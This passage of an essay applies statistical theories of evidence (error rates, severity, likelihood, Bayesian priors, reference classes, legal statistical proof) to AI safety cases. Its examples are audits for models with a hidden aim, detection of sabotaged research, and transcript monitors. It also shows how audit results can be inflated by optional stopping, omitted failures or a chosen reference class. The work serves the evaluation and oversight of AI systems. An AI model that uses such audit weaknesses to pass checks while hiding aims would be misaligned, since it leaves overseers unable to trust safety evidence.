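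Mayo (1982) replied in *On After-Trial Criticisms of Neyman-Pearson Theory of Statistics* that examples of this type prove less than the critics believed. Neyman and Pearson offered rules that seldom lead to error over many uses. They denied that an error probability applies to a specific conclusion, which is either true or false. A case in which a good rule gives a bad result shows that their theory lacks the measure of support that Hacking wanted. Critics who call the theory inadequate for this reason assume that it should provide such a measure, which is the point in dispute. Mayo also criticised Hacking's alternative. If likelihood alone measures support, a single toss of heads gives the greatest possible support to the hypothesis that the coin has heads on both sides, even when everyone knows that it doesn't. Hacking later abandoned his likelihood theory.

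Another critic, Spielman, wanted the probability that the specific conclusion is correct. He conceded that he had not refuted Neyman and Pearson if they cared only about long-run error rates, but wrote that their theory was then "too narrow to bother refuting".

Mayo's logic is sound, but it offers little help to a developer whose safety case concerns one system. On the reading of Neyman and Pearson that she defended in 1982, their error rates were never meant to measure the support for a single conclusion. The developer needs a further account, such as the theory of severity that Mayo later developed, to explain what error rates contribute to that support.

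### Error rates for narrow and clear results

In the 1970s the American statistician Jack Kiefer found a way to let error rates vary with the result. In *Admissibility of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, he kept the frequentist reading of confidence but wanted the stated figure to reflect how clear-cut the outcome was. As Brown (1978) describes in *A Contribution to Kiefer's Theory of Conditional Confidence Procedures*, the statistician reports an ordinary decision and a guaranteed probability that it is correct, given some observed feature of the data.

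Berger illustrates the idea with two readings of an unknown number, each equally likely to be one too high or one too low. If the readings differ, the number is exactly halfway between them. If they agree, one can only guess, say by subtracting one, and the guess is right half the time. This procedure gives the right answer in 75% of uses, but 75% is never a sensible report once the readings are in, because the answer is then either certain or only 50% likely to be right. There is only one instrument here, and the experimenter can tell from the readings which case applies. A frequentist can accept the separate figures of 100% and 50%, because they average to 75% over many uses.

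Audits allow the same treatment if they produce a score instead of a bare verdict. Suppose the coding audit, with its usual error rates, gives these results:

| | Clear pass | Narrow pass | Narrow flag | Clear flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 models with a hidden aim | 1 | 9 | 30 | 60 |
| 100 models without one | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The overall false-negative rate is 10%, as before. Kiefer's method gives separate error rates for clear and narrow results. Of the 61 models with a hidden aim that gave a clear result, one passed, a conditional false-negative rate of 1.6%. Of the 39 that gave a narrow result, nine passed, or 23%. At a base rate of 10%, a clear pass lowers the probability of a hidden aim to 0.18%, and a narrow pass lowers it only to 4.8%. A safety case that reports only "pass, with a false-negative rate of 10%" would not show whether the pass was clear or narrow.

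Berger's main example has the same structure. A researcher takes ten measurements to test whether an average effect is zero, with the type I error rate fixed at 5%. The statistic *z* is the distance of the observed average from zero, in standard errors, and the researcher rejects the hypothesis of zero effect if *z* is beyond about 2. Berger compares what followers of three schools would report for two values of *z* that lead to rejection. Fisher would give the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the effect were zero. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys would give the posterior probability that the effect is zero, starting from a prior probability of 50%.

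| Report | *z* = 2.3 | *z* = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neyman: type I error rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fisher: p-value | 0.021 | 0.0037 |
| Jeffreys: posterior probability of no effect | 0.28 | 0.11 |

Neyman's reported error rate is 0.05 for both results, and would still be 0.05 for *z* = 10. Fisher and Jeffreys disagreed about the numbers, but both thought it unscientific to ignore the difference between the results. The gap between their numbers depends on the hypothesis. Berger notes that p-values and posteriors are often similar for a one-sided hypothesis, such as "the failure rate is at or above the threshold", so the gap between Fisher's 0.021 and Jeffreys's 0.28 should not alarm a reader of safety cases too much. Neyman's 0.05 is uninformative whether or not the hypothesis is one-sided.

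Berger also calculates error probabilities for Cox's two instruments, one of which has twice the standard deviation of the other. The test is whether the true value is −1, the null hypothesis, or 1. For a reading of 4.0, his conditional probability of error in rejecting the null hypothesis is 0.03% with the precise instrument and 12% with the imprecise one. A reading that barely leads to rejection in the most powerful 5% test has a conditional error probability of 23% on either instrument.

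It is hard to decide which results count as equally clear-cut. Kiefer's theory permits almost any grouping, and the usual frequentist criteria do not determine which one to use. Some groupings give silly answers. In one of Berger's test cases, a grouping that Kiefer had suggested makes the error probability approach zero when the data favour the chosen hypothesis by only two to one. Berger instead calculates a p-value for each of the two hypotheses and treats two results as equally strong if the larger p-value, which belongs to the hypothesis that the test accepts, is the same for both results. The conditional error probabilities then equal the posterior probabilities for someone who began with 50% on each hypothesis. Berger regards this agreement between frequentist and Bayesian answers as the main attraction. It is less convenient for a safety case, where few people would start from 50%,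 and a reader with a prior of 10% has to convert the figure.

A developer can avoid the conversion by reporting the likelihood ratio for the exact result, such as "a score of 16", instead of for passes in general. Cox pointed out that methods based only on the observed likelihood ratio avoid the difficulty he raised, because the ratio is the same with or without conditioning. Berger also mentions using a middle region in which the tester announces no decision. This option suits audits well. A company could treat a narrow pass as a reason to continue the audit.

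Dividing passes into clear and narrow helps only if clear passes are right more often than narrow ones. In the experiment with sabotaged research records, auditors gave each record a probability of sabotage. The probability was below 30% in 10 of the 55 audits of sabotaged work and 13 of the 49 audits of honest work, which gives a clear pass a likelihood ratio of 0.69. It was between 30% and 50% in 15 audits of sabotaged work and 19 of honest work, a ratio of 0.70. A confident pass was therefore no stronger evidence of honest work than a hesitant one. These counts are small, but a developer that wants extra credit for a clear pass should have to show that clear passes have been more reliable on its test.

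### One system, many reference classes

In Cox's example, the instrument is clearly what to condition on, because it is the only relevant difference between occasions. A new AI model differs from earlier ones in many ways, and each defines another reference class, a set of cases over which someone could count an error rate. Suppose researchers have tried the coding audit on 100 faulty models, and the new model is large and specialises in coding. Assume again a prior of 10% and a false-positive rate of 20%. If the new model passes, the probability that it has a hidden aim depends on which of the 100 count as similar to it.

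| Reference class | Faulty models audited | Missed | Probability of a hidden aim after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 10 | 1.4% |
| Large models | 20 | 5 | 3.4% |
| Coding models | 30 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Large coding models | 2 | 0 | no usable estimate |

The narrowest class resembles the new model most closely, but it contains only two faulty models. An audit that missed three quarters of all faulty large coding models would still catch both one time in 16. Narrowing the class further would leave even less data, and no earlier model matches the new one in every respect. Researchers may also have built the 100 faulty models specifically to test the audit, in which case the new model arguably belongs to none of these classes.

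The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in 1949 that one should use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule excludes the average over all models once there are reliable figures for large ones. It doesn't determine whether to use the figure for large models or the one for coding models, because neither class contains the other. It also doesn't specify how much data makes a figure reliable. People could reasonably disagree about whether a row based on 20 models, or another based on 30, qualifies.

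Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, take an example of such a conflict from the philosopher Renée Bolinger. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid for admission. Among the 10 boy scouts there, nine paid, and among the three Canadians, two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if one goes by the whole crowd, 10% by the scouts and 33% by the Canadians. (These particular counts do settle the matter. Nine scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers, and there were only ten, so one payer must belong to both groups, and that can only be Alfred. With 20 payers in the crowd the puzzle would stand.)

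Wesley Salmon, another philosopher, required a proper reference class to be homogeneous, meaning that no way of dividing it further would change the probability. Fisher's third requirement is similar but covers only subsets that someone can recognise. Roth and Tolbert object that nobody could confirm Salmon's requirement with a finite amount of data, because it covers every possible division. Fisher's version is easier to apply, but it makes the right probability depend on what the assessor knows.

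The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the one that treats probabilities as frequencies. Someone who takes the probability of a hidden aim to be a degree of belief still has to decide which frequency in the table should guide that belief. Someone who takes it to be a propensity, a tendency of the process that produced the model, has to decide which features of that process to include in its description. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) applies Hájek's argument to a debate about individual probabilities. It concludes that replacing propensities with degrees of belief does not solve the problem, because the hard part is saying which objective facts should constrain those beliefs.

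Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem has no purely statistical solution for a single case, but they show that it shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Suppose two statistical models predict the risk of readmission for a hospital's patients. Both match the observed frequencies in every reference class that anyone has checked, yet they often disagree about individual patients. The patients on whom they disagree substantially form two new reference classes, one where the first model predicts the higher risk and one where the second does. At least one of these classes is fairly large. The models' average predictions for that class differ, so at least one model must be wrong about its readmission rate. The hospital can look up the actual rate and correct the wrong model, which lowers that model's squared error. Squared error can't fall below zero, so after a limited number of corrections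 the models agree about nearly everyone.

The amount of data needed is moderate for a hospital. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, the starting models are already fairly accurate and the aim is for them to agree to within five percentage points on 95% of patients. Reaching that aim with 95% confidence takes at most 800 rounds of correction and about 34,000 patients whose outcomes are known. A given patient may still be among the other 5%, on whom the models may disagree by more than five points.

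An AI developer could use this method for a monitor that screens millions of transcripts, if people labelled enough of them correctly. The method would not work for a verdict on a whole model, because far fewer than 34,000 models with known hidden aims have been audited. For that verdict, the developer has to justify a reference class in some other way, such as by giving a reason to expect hidden aims to be harder to find in larger models. If it has no such argument, it can report the result for every class it cannot rule out, and a cautious reader of the table above would use 3.4%. The developer should also choose the classes before the audit, so that it cannot pick the one that makes passing look most impressive.

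## Four accounts of what a single result shows

People who agree on a test's error rates and the reference class they are based on can still disagree about what those rates show about one result. Neyman thought error rates describe a rule for acting and imply nothing about the particular hypothesis. Mayo and other "error statisticians" use them to judge how thoroughly a test probed a particular claim. Likelihoodists discard the error rates and keep only the likelihood ratio of the observed result, while Bayesians combine that ratio with a prior probability.

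### No failures in 299 trials

Suppose the developer of the coding model tests it on 299 tasks, picked at random from those it would be given in use. The model fails a task if it takes a forbidden action, such as deleting a log. It fails none of the 299. The developer wants to claim that the failure rate *p*, the probability that the model fails a task, is below 1%.

The model gets through one task without failing with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is the same for every task, and a failure on one task makes a failure on another neither more nor less likely, these probabilities multiply. The model gets through two tasks with probability (1 − *p*)², and in general:

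P(no failures in n trials) = (1 − p)^n

Near-copies of a single task would violate the second assumption, and 299 of them might be worth little more than one. If both assumptions hold, the formula gives these figures:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 299 trials | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.24% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 4.95% | 95% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 26% |
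| 0.01% | 97% | 3% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

The number 299, from the second row, is the smallest number of trials for which a model with a 1% failure rate has less than a 5% chance of no failures. All four schools accept this table, but they use it differently.

### A rule for acting

The behavioural view came out of a dispute between two French mathematicians, Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel, about whether a calculation could show that a tight group of stars is a real system. Neyman and Pearson (1933) began *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* with this dispute. Bertrand thought a calculation could not show this. *Deconstructing the N-P versus Fisher Debates* (2018) quotes his argument that one could measure the closeness of the Pleiades by the smallest circle around them, by the largest angle between two of them, or in other ways, and every measure would come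 out surprisingly small. Borel replied that such tests can work if the tester picks a suitable measure before looking at the data.

Neyman and Pearson thought that the two men were answering different questions. They agreed with Bertrand about a particular group of stars, and wrote that no test based on probability can "by itself provide any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis. But they thought one could look for rules of behaviour that seldom lead to error in the long run, such as rejecting a hypothesis whenever some measured quantity exceeds a limit. They added that such a rule "tells us nothing" about whether the hypothesis is true in a particular case. In a footnote they made an exception for conclusive results, such as finding a black ball in a bag, which proves that the bag contains at least one. Similarly, one failure would have proved that the coding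 model's failure rate is not zero, though no number of successes could prove that it is zero.

For the coding model, the null hypothesis is that it fails on 1% or more of tasks, and the rule is to approve it only if it has no failures in 299 tasks. This rule approves a model with a 1% failure rate 4.95% of the time, and a worse model less often, so it meets a 5% limit on wrong approvals. The developer therefore approves the model, and a strict follower of Neyman would say nothing further about it. The rule also rejects 26% of models with a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold. Neyman and Pearson left it to the investigator to balance the two errors. They compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, where the answer depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals.

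Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, went further and argued that the last step of any piece of research is an act of will, not reasoning. His example was Fisher's analysis of the coat colours of mice from four series of crosses. The p-value was below 1%, and Fisher concluded that the departures from constant proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman pointed out that this does not follow, because chance alone produces such a p-value about once in 100 experiments. In his view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk by deciding to behave from then on as if the departures were real.

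The usual objection is that a long-run guarantee is irrelevant to someone with a single case to judge. Pearson saw this difficulty. *Did Pearson Reject the Neyman-Pearson Philosophy of Statistics?* (Mayo, 1992) collects his remarks, including a 1947 paper that distinguishes routine decisions from "an isolated investigation of considerable importance". His example of an isolated investigation was a trial of two types of naval shell, in which two of twelve shells of one type and five of eight of the other failed to pierce a plate. One analysis gave a p-value of 0.052 and another gave 0.025. Under an automatic 5% rule, the conclusion would depend on the choice of analysis, but Pearson wrote that no responsible statistician would follow such a rule here. He asked whether people use error rates in isolated cases because imagining repetitions helps them think clearly, or because they want to limit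 their mistakes across many different investigations, but he declined to give a firm answer.

The second of these reasons is a behaviourist's best reply. The long run can include different tests. A regulator that applies a different test to every system, each with a 5% limit, will still approve no more than about 5% of the unacceptable systems it sees. This gives a regulator good reason to insist on such limits, but it means less to a developer with one model to release. It means very little if one wrong approval could do irreversible harm, because correct approvals elsewhere would not make up for it.

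Neither founder held the strict view consistently. Fisher mocked it by comparing its followers to Russians who expect science to serve a five-year plan. Pearson replied in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* (1955) that there had been no "sudden descent upon British soil of Russian ideas", and that "the original heresy" was his own. Mayo explains that the heresy was to insist that a test consider alternative hypotheses. Pearson ended his reply by leaving "inductive behaviour" to Neyman.

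Neyman sometimes drew conclusions about single hypotheses. *Neyman distinguishing tests of statistical hypotheses and tests of significance* (2015) quotes his warning that it is "a little rash" to trust a hypothesis just because a test failed to reject it. He thought one should first study the test's power, the probability that it detects a departure of a given size. He wrote that a power above 0.95 would have changed the situation radically. The 299 tasks have a power of almost exactly 0.95 to reveal a failure rate of 1%. By this standard, a developer who saw no failures would have some reason to believe that this particular model's failure rate is below 1%.

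### How well a test probes a claim

The American statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to turn that thought into a principle. *Toward Error-Statistical Principles of Evidence in Statistical Inference* (Jinn, 2014) describes how, in the early 1960s, he was attracted to the likelihood ratio as a direct measure of the strength of evidence. He later rejected the principle behind it because it gave no control over error probabilities, and proposed what he called the confidence concept. It holds that a concept of evidence is plausible only if it seldom yields strong evidence for a hypothesis over its rival when the rival is true, and yields it much more often when the hypothesis is true.

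Suppose a developer treats 299 tasks without a failure as strong evidence that the failure rate is zero rather than 1%. The developer will find this evidence 4.95% of the time if the rate is 1% and always if it is zero, so the practice satisfies the confidence concept. A behaviourist would use the same numbers, but Birnbaum used such numbers to interpret the result. Pearson, commenting on a draft of Birnbaum's in 1974, admitted that he and Neyman should have distinguished the two readings. He thought people had concentrated on the behavioural one "to an absurd extent often".

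Jinn criticizes the confidence concept for using only error probabilities fixed before the test. A tester can satisfy it and still not know which claims the result supports. Mayo's severity is meant to solve this problem, because a tester can calculate it for any claim once the result is known.

For the coding model, the last column of the table gives the severity. If the failure rate were 1%, the probability of at least one failure would have been 95%, and it would have been higher for any rate above 1%, so the claim "below 1%" has passed with a severity of 95%. The claim "below 0.1%" has passed with a severity of only 26%, because a model that fails once in 1,000 tasks would probably have had a clean record too. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, recommend reporting severity for several claims, and they consider a result a poor indication of any claim whose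 severity is below 50%. By that standard, the clean record doesn't support any claim stronger than "below 0.23%".

This protects readers against a common overstatement. A developer may prove that its test has a 5% error limit for a failure rate of 1%, and then write in its safety case that the model "does not take forbidden actions", a stronger claim that the test barely probed.

Mayo illustrates the reasoning with an exam. A score of 65% is poor evidence that a student knows most of the material if students who know only a fifth of it would often score 65%, however well the score fits the claim. Severity is still a property of the testing, and a severity of 95% for "below 1%" does not mean the claim has a 95% probability of being true, for the reasons raised in the dispute over base rates.

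Mayo (1985), in *Behavioristic, Evidentialist, and Learning Models of Statistical Testing*, presents this as a third alternative to treating tests as rules for acting or as measures of support. On her view, tests are mainly tools for learning about the process that produced the data. She argues that error rates describe what a test was capable of detecting, which an investigator needs to know even if nobody will ever repeat the test. She is replying to critics who had argued that error rates suit quality control in a factory but mislead anyone who reads them as measures of evidence.

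### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

The probability that a test would have revealed a fault depends on results that did not occur, and therefore on what the tester would have done in other circumstances. Many statisticians find this unacceptable.

Suppose two developers each test a model on 400 tasks, and each model fails only on the last one. The first developer had planned to run 400 tasks, and the second had planned to stop at the first failure. Their logs are identical. The error probability is the chance that a model with a 1% failure rate would do at least this well. For the first developer, this means at most one failure in 400 tasks, which has a probability of 9.0%. For the second, it means no failures in the first 399 tasks, which has a probability of 1.8%. With a 5% limit on the error probability, the second developer may claim a failure rate below 1%, but the first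 may not.

A Bayesian or a likelihoodist would treat the two developers alike. The probability of the logged sequence is *p* × (1 − *p*)^399 in both cases. This expression, as a function of *p* with the data held fixed, is the likelihood function. If the first developer counts failures without recording their order, the function is multiplied by 400, the number of places where the failure could have occurred. The factor is the same for every *p*, so it doesn't affect comparisons between failure rates. For either developer, the result is 3.7 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 1%.

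The likelihood principle is the general version of this. As Jinn defines it, if two experiments on the same unknown quantity give results whose likelihood functions differ only by a constant factor, the results provide the same evidence about that quantity. The principle follows from Bayes' theorem. The posterior for each failure rate is its prior times its likelihood, divided by the total of these products over all the rates, so a constant factor cancels. Bayesians and likelihoodists accept the principle and don't need to know the stopping rule once they have the full record. Behaviourists and error statisticians reject the principle.

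The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley considered the dependence on stopping rules a sign that error statistics is incoherent. Mayo quotes him repeating a question from Jeffreys, who asked why an inference should depend on results that might have happened but did not. The example of the two developers gives the question some force, because both models did the same things and only their developers' intentions differed.

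Error statisticians reply that the intention matters when it makes a favourable result easier to get. Suppose a developer approves its model if it has no failures in 299 tasks. If there is exactly one failure, the developer extends the test to 473 tasks and approves the model if there are no more failures. Each criterion would meet the 5% limit on its own, but a developer that uses both approves a model with a 1% failure rate 7.6% of the time. If the developer can keep extending the test until the record would pass at 5% by itself, it is certain to approve such a model eventually, though that may take an enormous number of tasks. *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) quotes Pearson on the idea behind this reply. He held that planning and interpretation "formed part of a single whole", and he was less interested in cases where someone hands a statistician data and asks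 for a conclusion.

The two sides agree more than these examples suggest, because the likelihood principle does not permit leaving out data. A developer might restart its count after every failure until the model completes 299 tasks in a row. At a failure rate of 1%, this takes about 1,900 tasks on average and involves about 19 failures. If the developer reports only the last 299 tasks, every school will reject the report because it omits the failures, which are part of the evidence. If it reports all 1,900, a Bayesian can use the whole record without asking why testing stopped, and will not conclude that the failure rate is close to zero.

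The reviewer of a safety case usually can't be sure of having the whole record. The developer chooses when to stop testing and benefits from a good result, so a plan published in advance is useful to a Bayesian reviewer too, because it helps them check that nothing is missing.

### The likelihood ratio alone

The statistician Richard Royall separated three questions that people often confuse. *Statistics, Foundations of* illustrates them with a medical test. When a patient tests positive, one can ask whether the result is evidence of infection, how strongly to believe that the patient is infected, and whether to treat the patient. Belief depends on a prior, and treatment also depends on costs and benefits. Likelihoodists answer only the question about evidence. They use what Hacking named the law of likelihood: a result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the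 first, and the likelihood ratio measures the strength of that support.

According to the publisher's description of Royall's *Statistical Evidence*, this law supplies the explicit concept of evidence that the schools of Fisher and of Neyman and Pearson lack. A clean record on the coding model's 299 tasks is certain if its failure rate is zero and has a probability of 4.95% if the rate is 1%, so for a likelihoodist the result favours zero over 1% by a factor of about 20. It favours 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 15, but it favours zero over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.35, so it barely distinguishes a perfect model from one that fails once in 1,000 tasks.

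The severity of 26% leads to the same conclusion because, for a clean record, the severity of the claim "below *p*" is one minus the probability of the record at *p*. The schools reach different conclusions when failures have occurred, or when someone chooses the hypotheses after seeing the data.

Mayo's two-headed coin illustrated that second danger, and Royall himself gave a version with cards. Someone turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. This is 52 times as probable with a trick deck containing only aces of diamonds as with a normal deck. Mayo and Hand quote the statistician George Barnard's more general version, that there is always a rival hypothesis on which things "just had to turn out the way they actually did".

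One such rival hypothesis for the coding model is that it fails on every possible task except the 299 in the test. This fits the results perfectly, and its likelihood is 20 times that of a 1% failure rate, the same ratio as for the hypothesis that the model never fails. Mayo and Hand object that someone who looks only at the likelihood ratio cannot account for how often such a procedure finds strong support for something false.

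One answer is that evidence differs from belief. The card favours the trick deck by a factor of 52, but that is too small to convince people who thought a trick deck very unlikely beforehand. In *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), Mayo objects that the evidence still favours the trick deck, but a reader who distinguishes Royall's three questions will not be misled by the card.

Likelihoodists have a better answer when the tester names the hypotheses in advance. Suppose a developer decides to stop as soon as its results are at least 20 times as probable at a failure rate of 0.1% as at 1%. Every record on which it could stop is at most one twentieth as probable at 1% as at 0.1%. The probabilities of these records at 0.1% sum to at most one, so their probabilities at 1% sum to at most one twentieth. A model with a 1% failure rate therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever producing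 such a record, however long the developer keeps testing. Mayo and Hand accept that likelihood ratios control error in this way for two exact hypotheses fixed in advance. Likelihoodists thus have some protection against a developer that keeps testing until it likes the result, even though they ignore the stopping rule.

A safety case, however, usually claims that the failure rate lies within a range, such as "below 1%". If the system has never failed, a likelihoodist can say that the data favour the whole range, because every rate below 1% makes the record more probable than any rate above 1% does. But a single failure rules out a rate of zero, so that rate now makes the record less probable than a rate of 1% does. A strict likelihoodist then can't say that the data favour the range as a whole, even if the system failed only once in a million tasks. Mayo and Hand make this objection with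 a vaccine trial, where the claim that efficacy exceeds 30% includes an efficacy of 100%. Error statisticians avoid the problem by testing the boundary of the range, and Bayesians avoid it by averaging over the rates within the range.

### A probability for the failure rate

Averaging requires a prior. In the simplest case, a Bayesian considers only two failure rates, zero and 1%, and multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio. From even odds, 299 clean tasks leave a probability of about 5% that the rate is 1%. Prior odds of nine to one in favour of the 1% rate leave a probability of 31%, and odds of 99 to one leave 83%.

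These three people have seen the same test and accept the same formula, yet one would probably release the model and another would not. Mayo considers this a serious defect in an account of evidence, because scientists want to know what the data show apart from anyone's initial opinions. She quotes Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern subjective school, who described the theory of personal probability as "a code of consistency for the person applying it". A developer can follow such a code and still be badly wrong about its model.

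Bayesians can reply that more data reduce the disagreement. After another 299 clean tasks, the person who started from even odds assigns the 1% rate a probability of 0.2%, and the one who started at nine to one assigns it 2.2%. They can also repeat that whoever decides about release needs a prior, even after learning that "below 1%" passed with a severity of 95%.

Leaving a failure rate out of the calculation amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no amount of data can change. If the Bayesian adds a rate of 0.1% and gives all three rates equal priors, the probability after the clean record is 3% for the 1% rate and 41% for the 0.1% rate. The 41% may matter more for a model that will carry out millions of tasks, and it does not appear in the calculation with two rates.

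A developer can write its safety case without first choosing one of these accounts. If it publishes the number of tasks and failures, readers can calculate the likelihood ratio for any two failure rates. To calculate an error limit or a severity, they also need the developer's rule for ending the test, which they cannot infer from the results.

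## When group statistics justify a finding about one case

A safety case usually concludes that one system is safe enough to deploy, much as a court uses evidence to reach a verdict about one defendant. Courts often refuse to find a defendant guilty or liable when the only evidence is statistics about a group, even if those statistics make guilt or liability very probable. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether this refusal makes sense.

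### Gatecrashers, prisoners and buses

The rodeo with the Canadian boy scout is a variant of a case that the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published in 1977. *The Specific Evidence Rule* (Kotsoglou, 2022) retells the original. A thousand people watched the rodeo and only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say who climbed over the fence. The organisers sue one spectator. Civil courts normally ask only whether a claim is more probable than not, and the probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, so the organisers should win. But the same reasoning applies to everyone else in the crowd, so the organisers could collect from all 1,000 people, including the 499 who paid. Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that a spectator should lose on such evidence.

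A margin of 0.1 percentage points makes this an extreme case. The law professor Charles Nesson proposed a case with a much higher probability. Twenty-five prisoners are in an enclosed yard, and 24 of them murder a guard together while the other hides in a shed. Nobody can tell which prisoner hid, so each has a 96% probability of being guilty, yet most people would hesitate to convict any one of them. Shaviro suggests in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice* that the starkly numerical form of the evidence may be part of the reason.

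Courts have also hesitated to rely on group statistics. In 1945 the highest court of Massachusetts ruled against a driver whom an unidentified bus had forced into a parked car. The defendant ran the only bus line on that street, but the court held that "mathematical chances" in the driver's favour were not enough. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) uses a simpler example with two scenarios. In one, the Blue Bus Company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In the other, a witness identifies the bus as one of the company's, and 70% of her identifications in such conditions are right. Her 70% is a predictive value, so the probability that the company is liable is the same in both scenarios. Courts will accept the witness and usually reject the market share. Defending this practice requires a difference between the two kinds of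 evidence other than probability.

### A causal link to the individual

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, suspected that people find statistical evidence inadequate because it lacks a causal connection with the fact in dispute. In her example, a wildly driven taxi causes an accident in a town where six out of ten taxis are red and belong to Red Cab. If a witness says the taxi looked red, the taxi's color would explain her testimony. If Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening and it turned into a drunken brawl, the party would explain why a red taxi caused the accident. The proportion of red taxis in the town has neither kind of connection with the accident.

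Some statistics pass this test. Suppose a rejected job applicant shows that the racial make-up of a company's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection, so Thomson counts the figures as evidence about this applicant.

Thomson also tried to explain why a causal link matters even though it need not raise the probability. Suppose Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, and Alfred tells him, "I know you are going to lose." Alfred is 95% likely to be right, but he has no inside information, and he has invited Bert to throw the tickets away. If Bert loses, Alfred was right only by luck. Thomson thinks someone who says "I know" needs something that guarantees the claim, and must be surer of this guarantee the more the listener could lose by relying on the claim. A person who put a chicken in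 the refrigerator this morning can normally say that it is still there, but he should get up and look if a mistake would be terrible.

A witness with a secret grudge is a problem for the causal test. Suppose she saw a bus owned by the Blue Bus company and said so, but would have blamed the company whichever bus she had seen. Then her testimony is not explained by who owned the bus. A court that didn't know about the grudge would still be right to accept her word, so a verdict can be reasonable without the causal link.

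### Whether the finding would have been different

Enoch and colleagues borrow a condition called sensitivity from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not hold it if it were false. (This is a property of a single belief and differs from the sensitivity of a test.) The lottery player from the dispute over base rates knows only the odds, so her belief that she has lost is not sensitive. Enoch and colleagues compare her with a player who had better odds to begin with but has checked the result in a newspaper and not found her number. Each now has a one in a million chance of having won, yet most people would say that only the newspaper reader knows she has lost. Her belief is sensitive because the newspaper would most probably have printed her number if she had won.

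The bus witness is like the newspaper. If another company's bus had caused the harm, she would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70% of the buses.

Enoch and colleagues deny that courts should care about the sensitivity of evidence for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would make a fetish of sensitivity. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* they repeat that the similarity to lotteries explains people's intuitions about statistical evidence but does not justify using those intuitions to guide the law.

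Their own defence of the courts is about incentives, and adapts Chris Sanchirico's work on evidence about a defendant's character. Suppose John is standing outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket, and 98% of the people inside have not paid. If courts convict on that figure, they will convict John whether he pays or not, because his own choice hardly changes the percentage. The threat of conviction then gives him no reason to pay, whereas it does if courts rely on video footage.

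Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, objects that the sensitivity condition sorts cases wrongly. The witness with a grudge gives insensitive testimony that a court may accept. In Smith's other main example, a hundred people walk out of a looted electronics shop with televisions, only one of which was paid for, and the police stop Joe with one of them. Suppose that Joe stole it on impulse and would otherwise have gone home with nothing. The evidence is then sensitive to his guilt, because the police would not have found him carrying a television if he had not stolen one. It would still be wrong to convict him just because 99% of the televisions were stolen. If Joe is instead the one honest customer, the same evidence is insensitive, so a jury can't work out whether the condition holds without first deciding whether he is guilty.

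This last point seems to rule out using sensitivity as a standard of proof, but it is a weaker objection to the argument from incentives. A legislator can judge in advance whether a kind of evidence tends to change with what people do, without knowing the truth about any particular defendant.

### Errors that need explaining

Smith proposes replacing sensitivity with a condition that a jury can check from the evidence in front of it. Evidence gives a claim "normic support" if, given that evidence, the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. If the bus witness is wrong, there must be a reason. Perhaps she lied, hallucinated, or saw another company's bus with a Blue Bus logo. But no explanation is needed if the bus happened to belong to the company with 30% of the market, or if Joe happened to be the one customer who paid.

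Smith offers normic support as a necessary condition for a verdict, and he concedes that high probability may also be needed. So many things can distort eyewitness testimony that a witness may be fairly likely to be wrong, even though each particular mistake would have an explanation. He also admits that he has not shown why a legal system should value normic support. This is a serious gap, because an innocent person in prison is no better off if the court's mistake has an explanation.

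### Knowledge as the standard

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge. A juror who has only the 96% figure does not know that this particular prisoner took part in the murder. *The Reasonable and the Relevant* develops the related idea that evidence can address a specific way a claim might be wrong, as well as make the claim more probable. In the prison yard, the claim would be wrong if the defendant was the man in the shed. Testimony that someone saw him strike the guard would address that possibility, but the fact that 24 of the 25 prisoners took part does not.

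Every verdict could be wrong, so Moss needs to say which possibilities of error a juror may ignore. Part of her answer is a moral norm, the "rule of consideration", under which people forming beliefs about a person should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception to the statistics. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's whole account depends on this norm and rejects it. The norm also can't explain the lottery cases, because people deny that a ticket's owner knows it has lost even though assuming so doesn't wrong the ticket.

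Courts may have a simpler reason to want knowledge. According to *Statistical Evidence, Assertions and Responsibility*, a verdict is an assertion that the defendant is guilty or liable, so it falls under the philosopher Timothy Williamson's rule that one should assert only what one knows. Because this argument relies on a verdict being an assertion, it also applies to other kinds of assertion.

### Why a high probability might be enough

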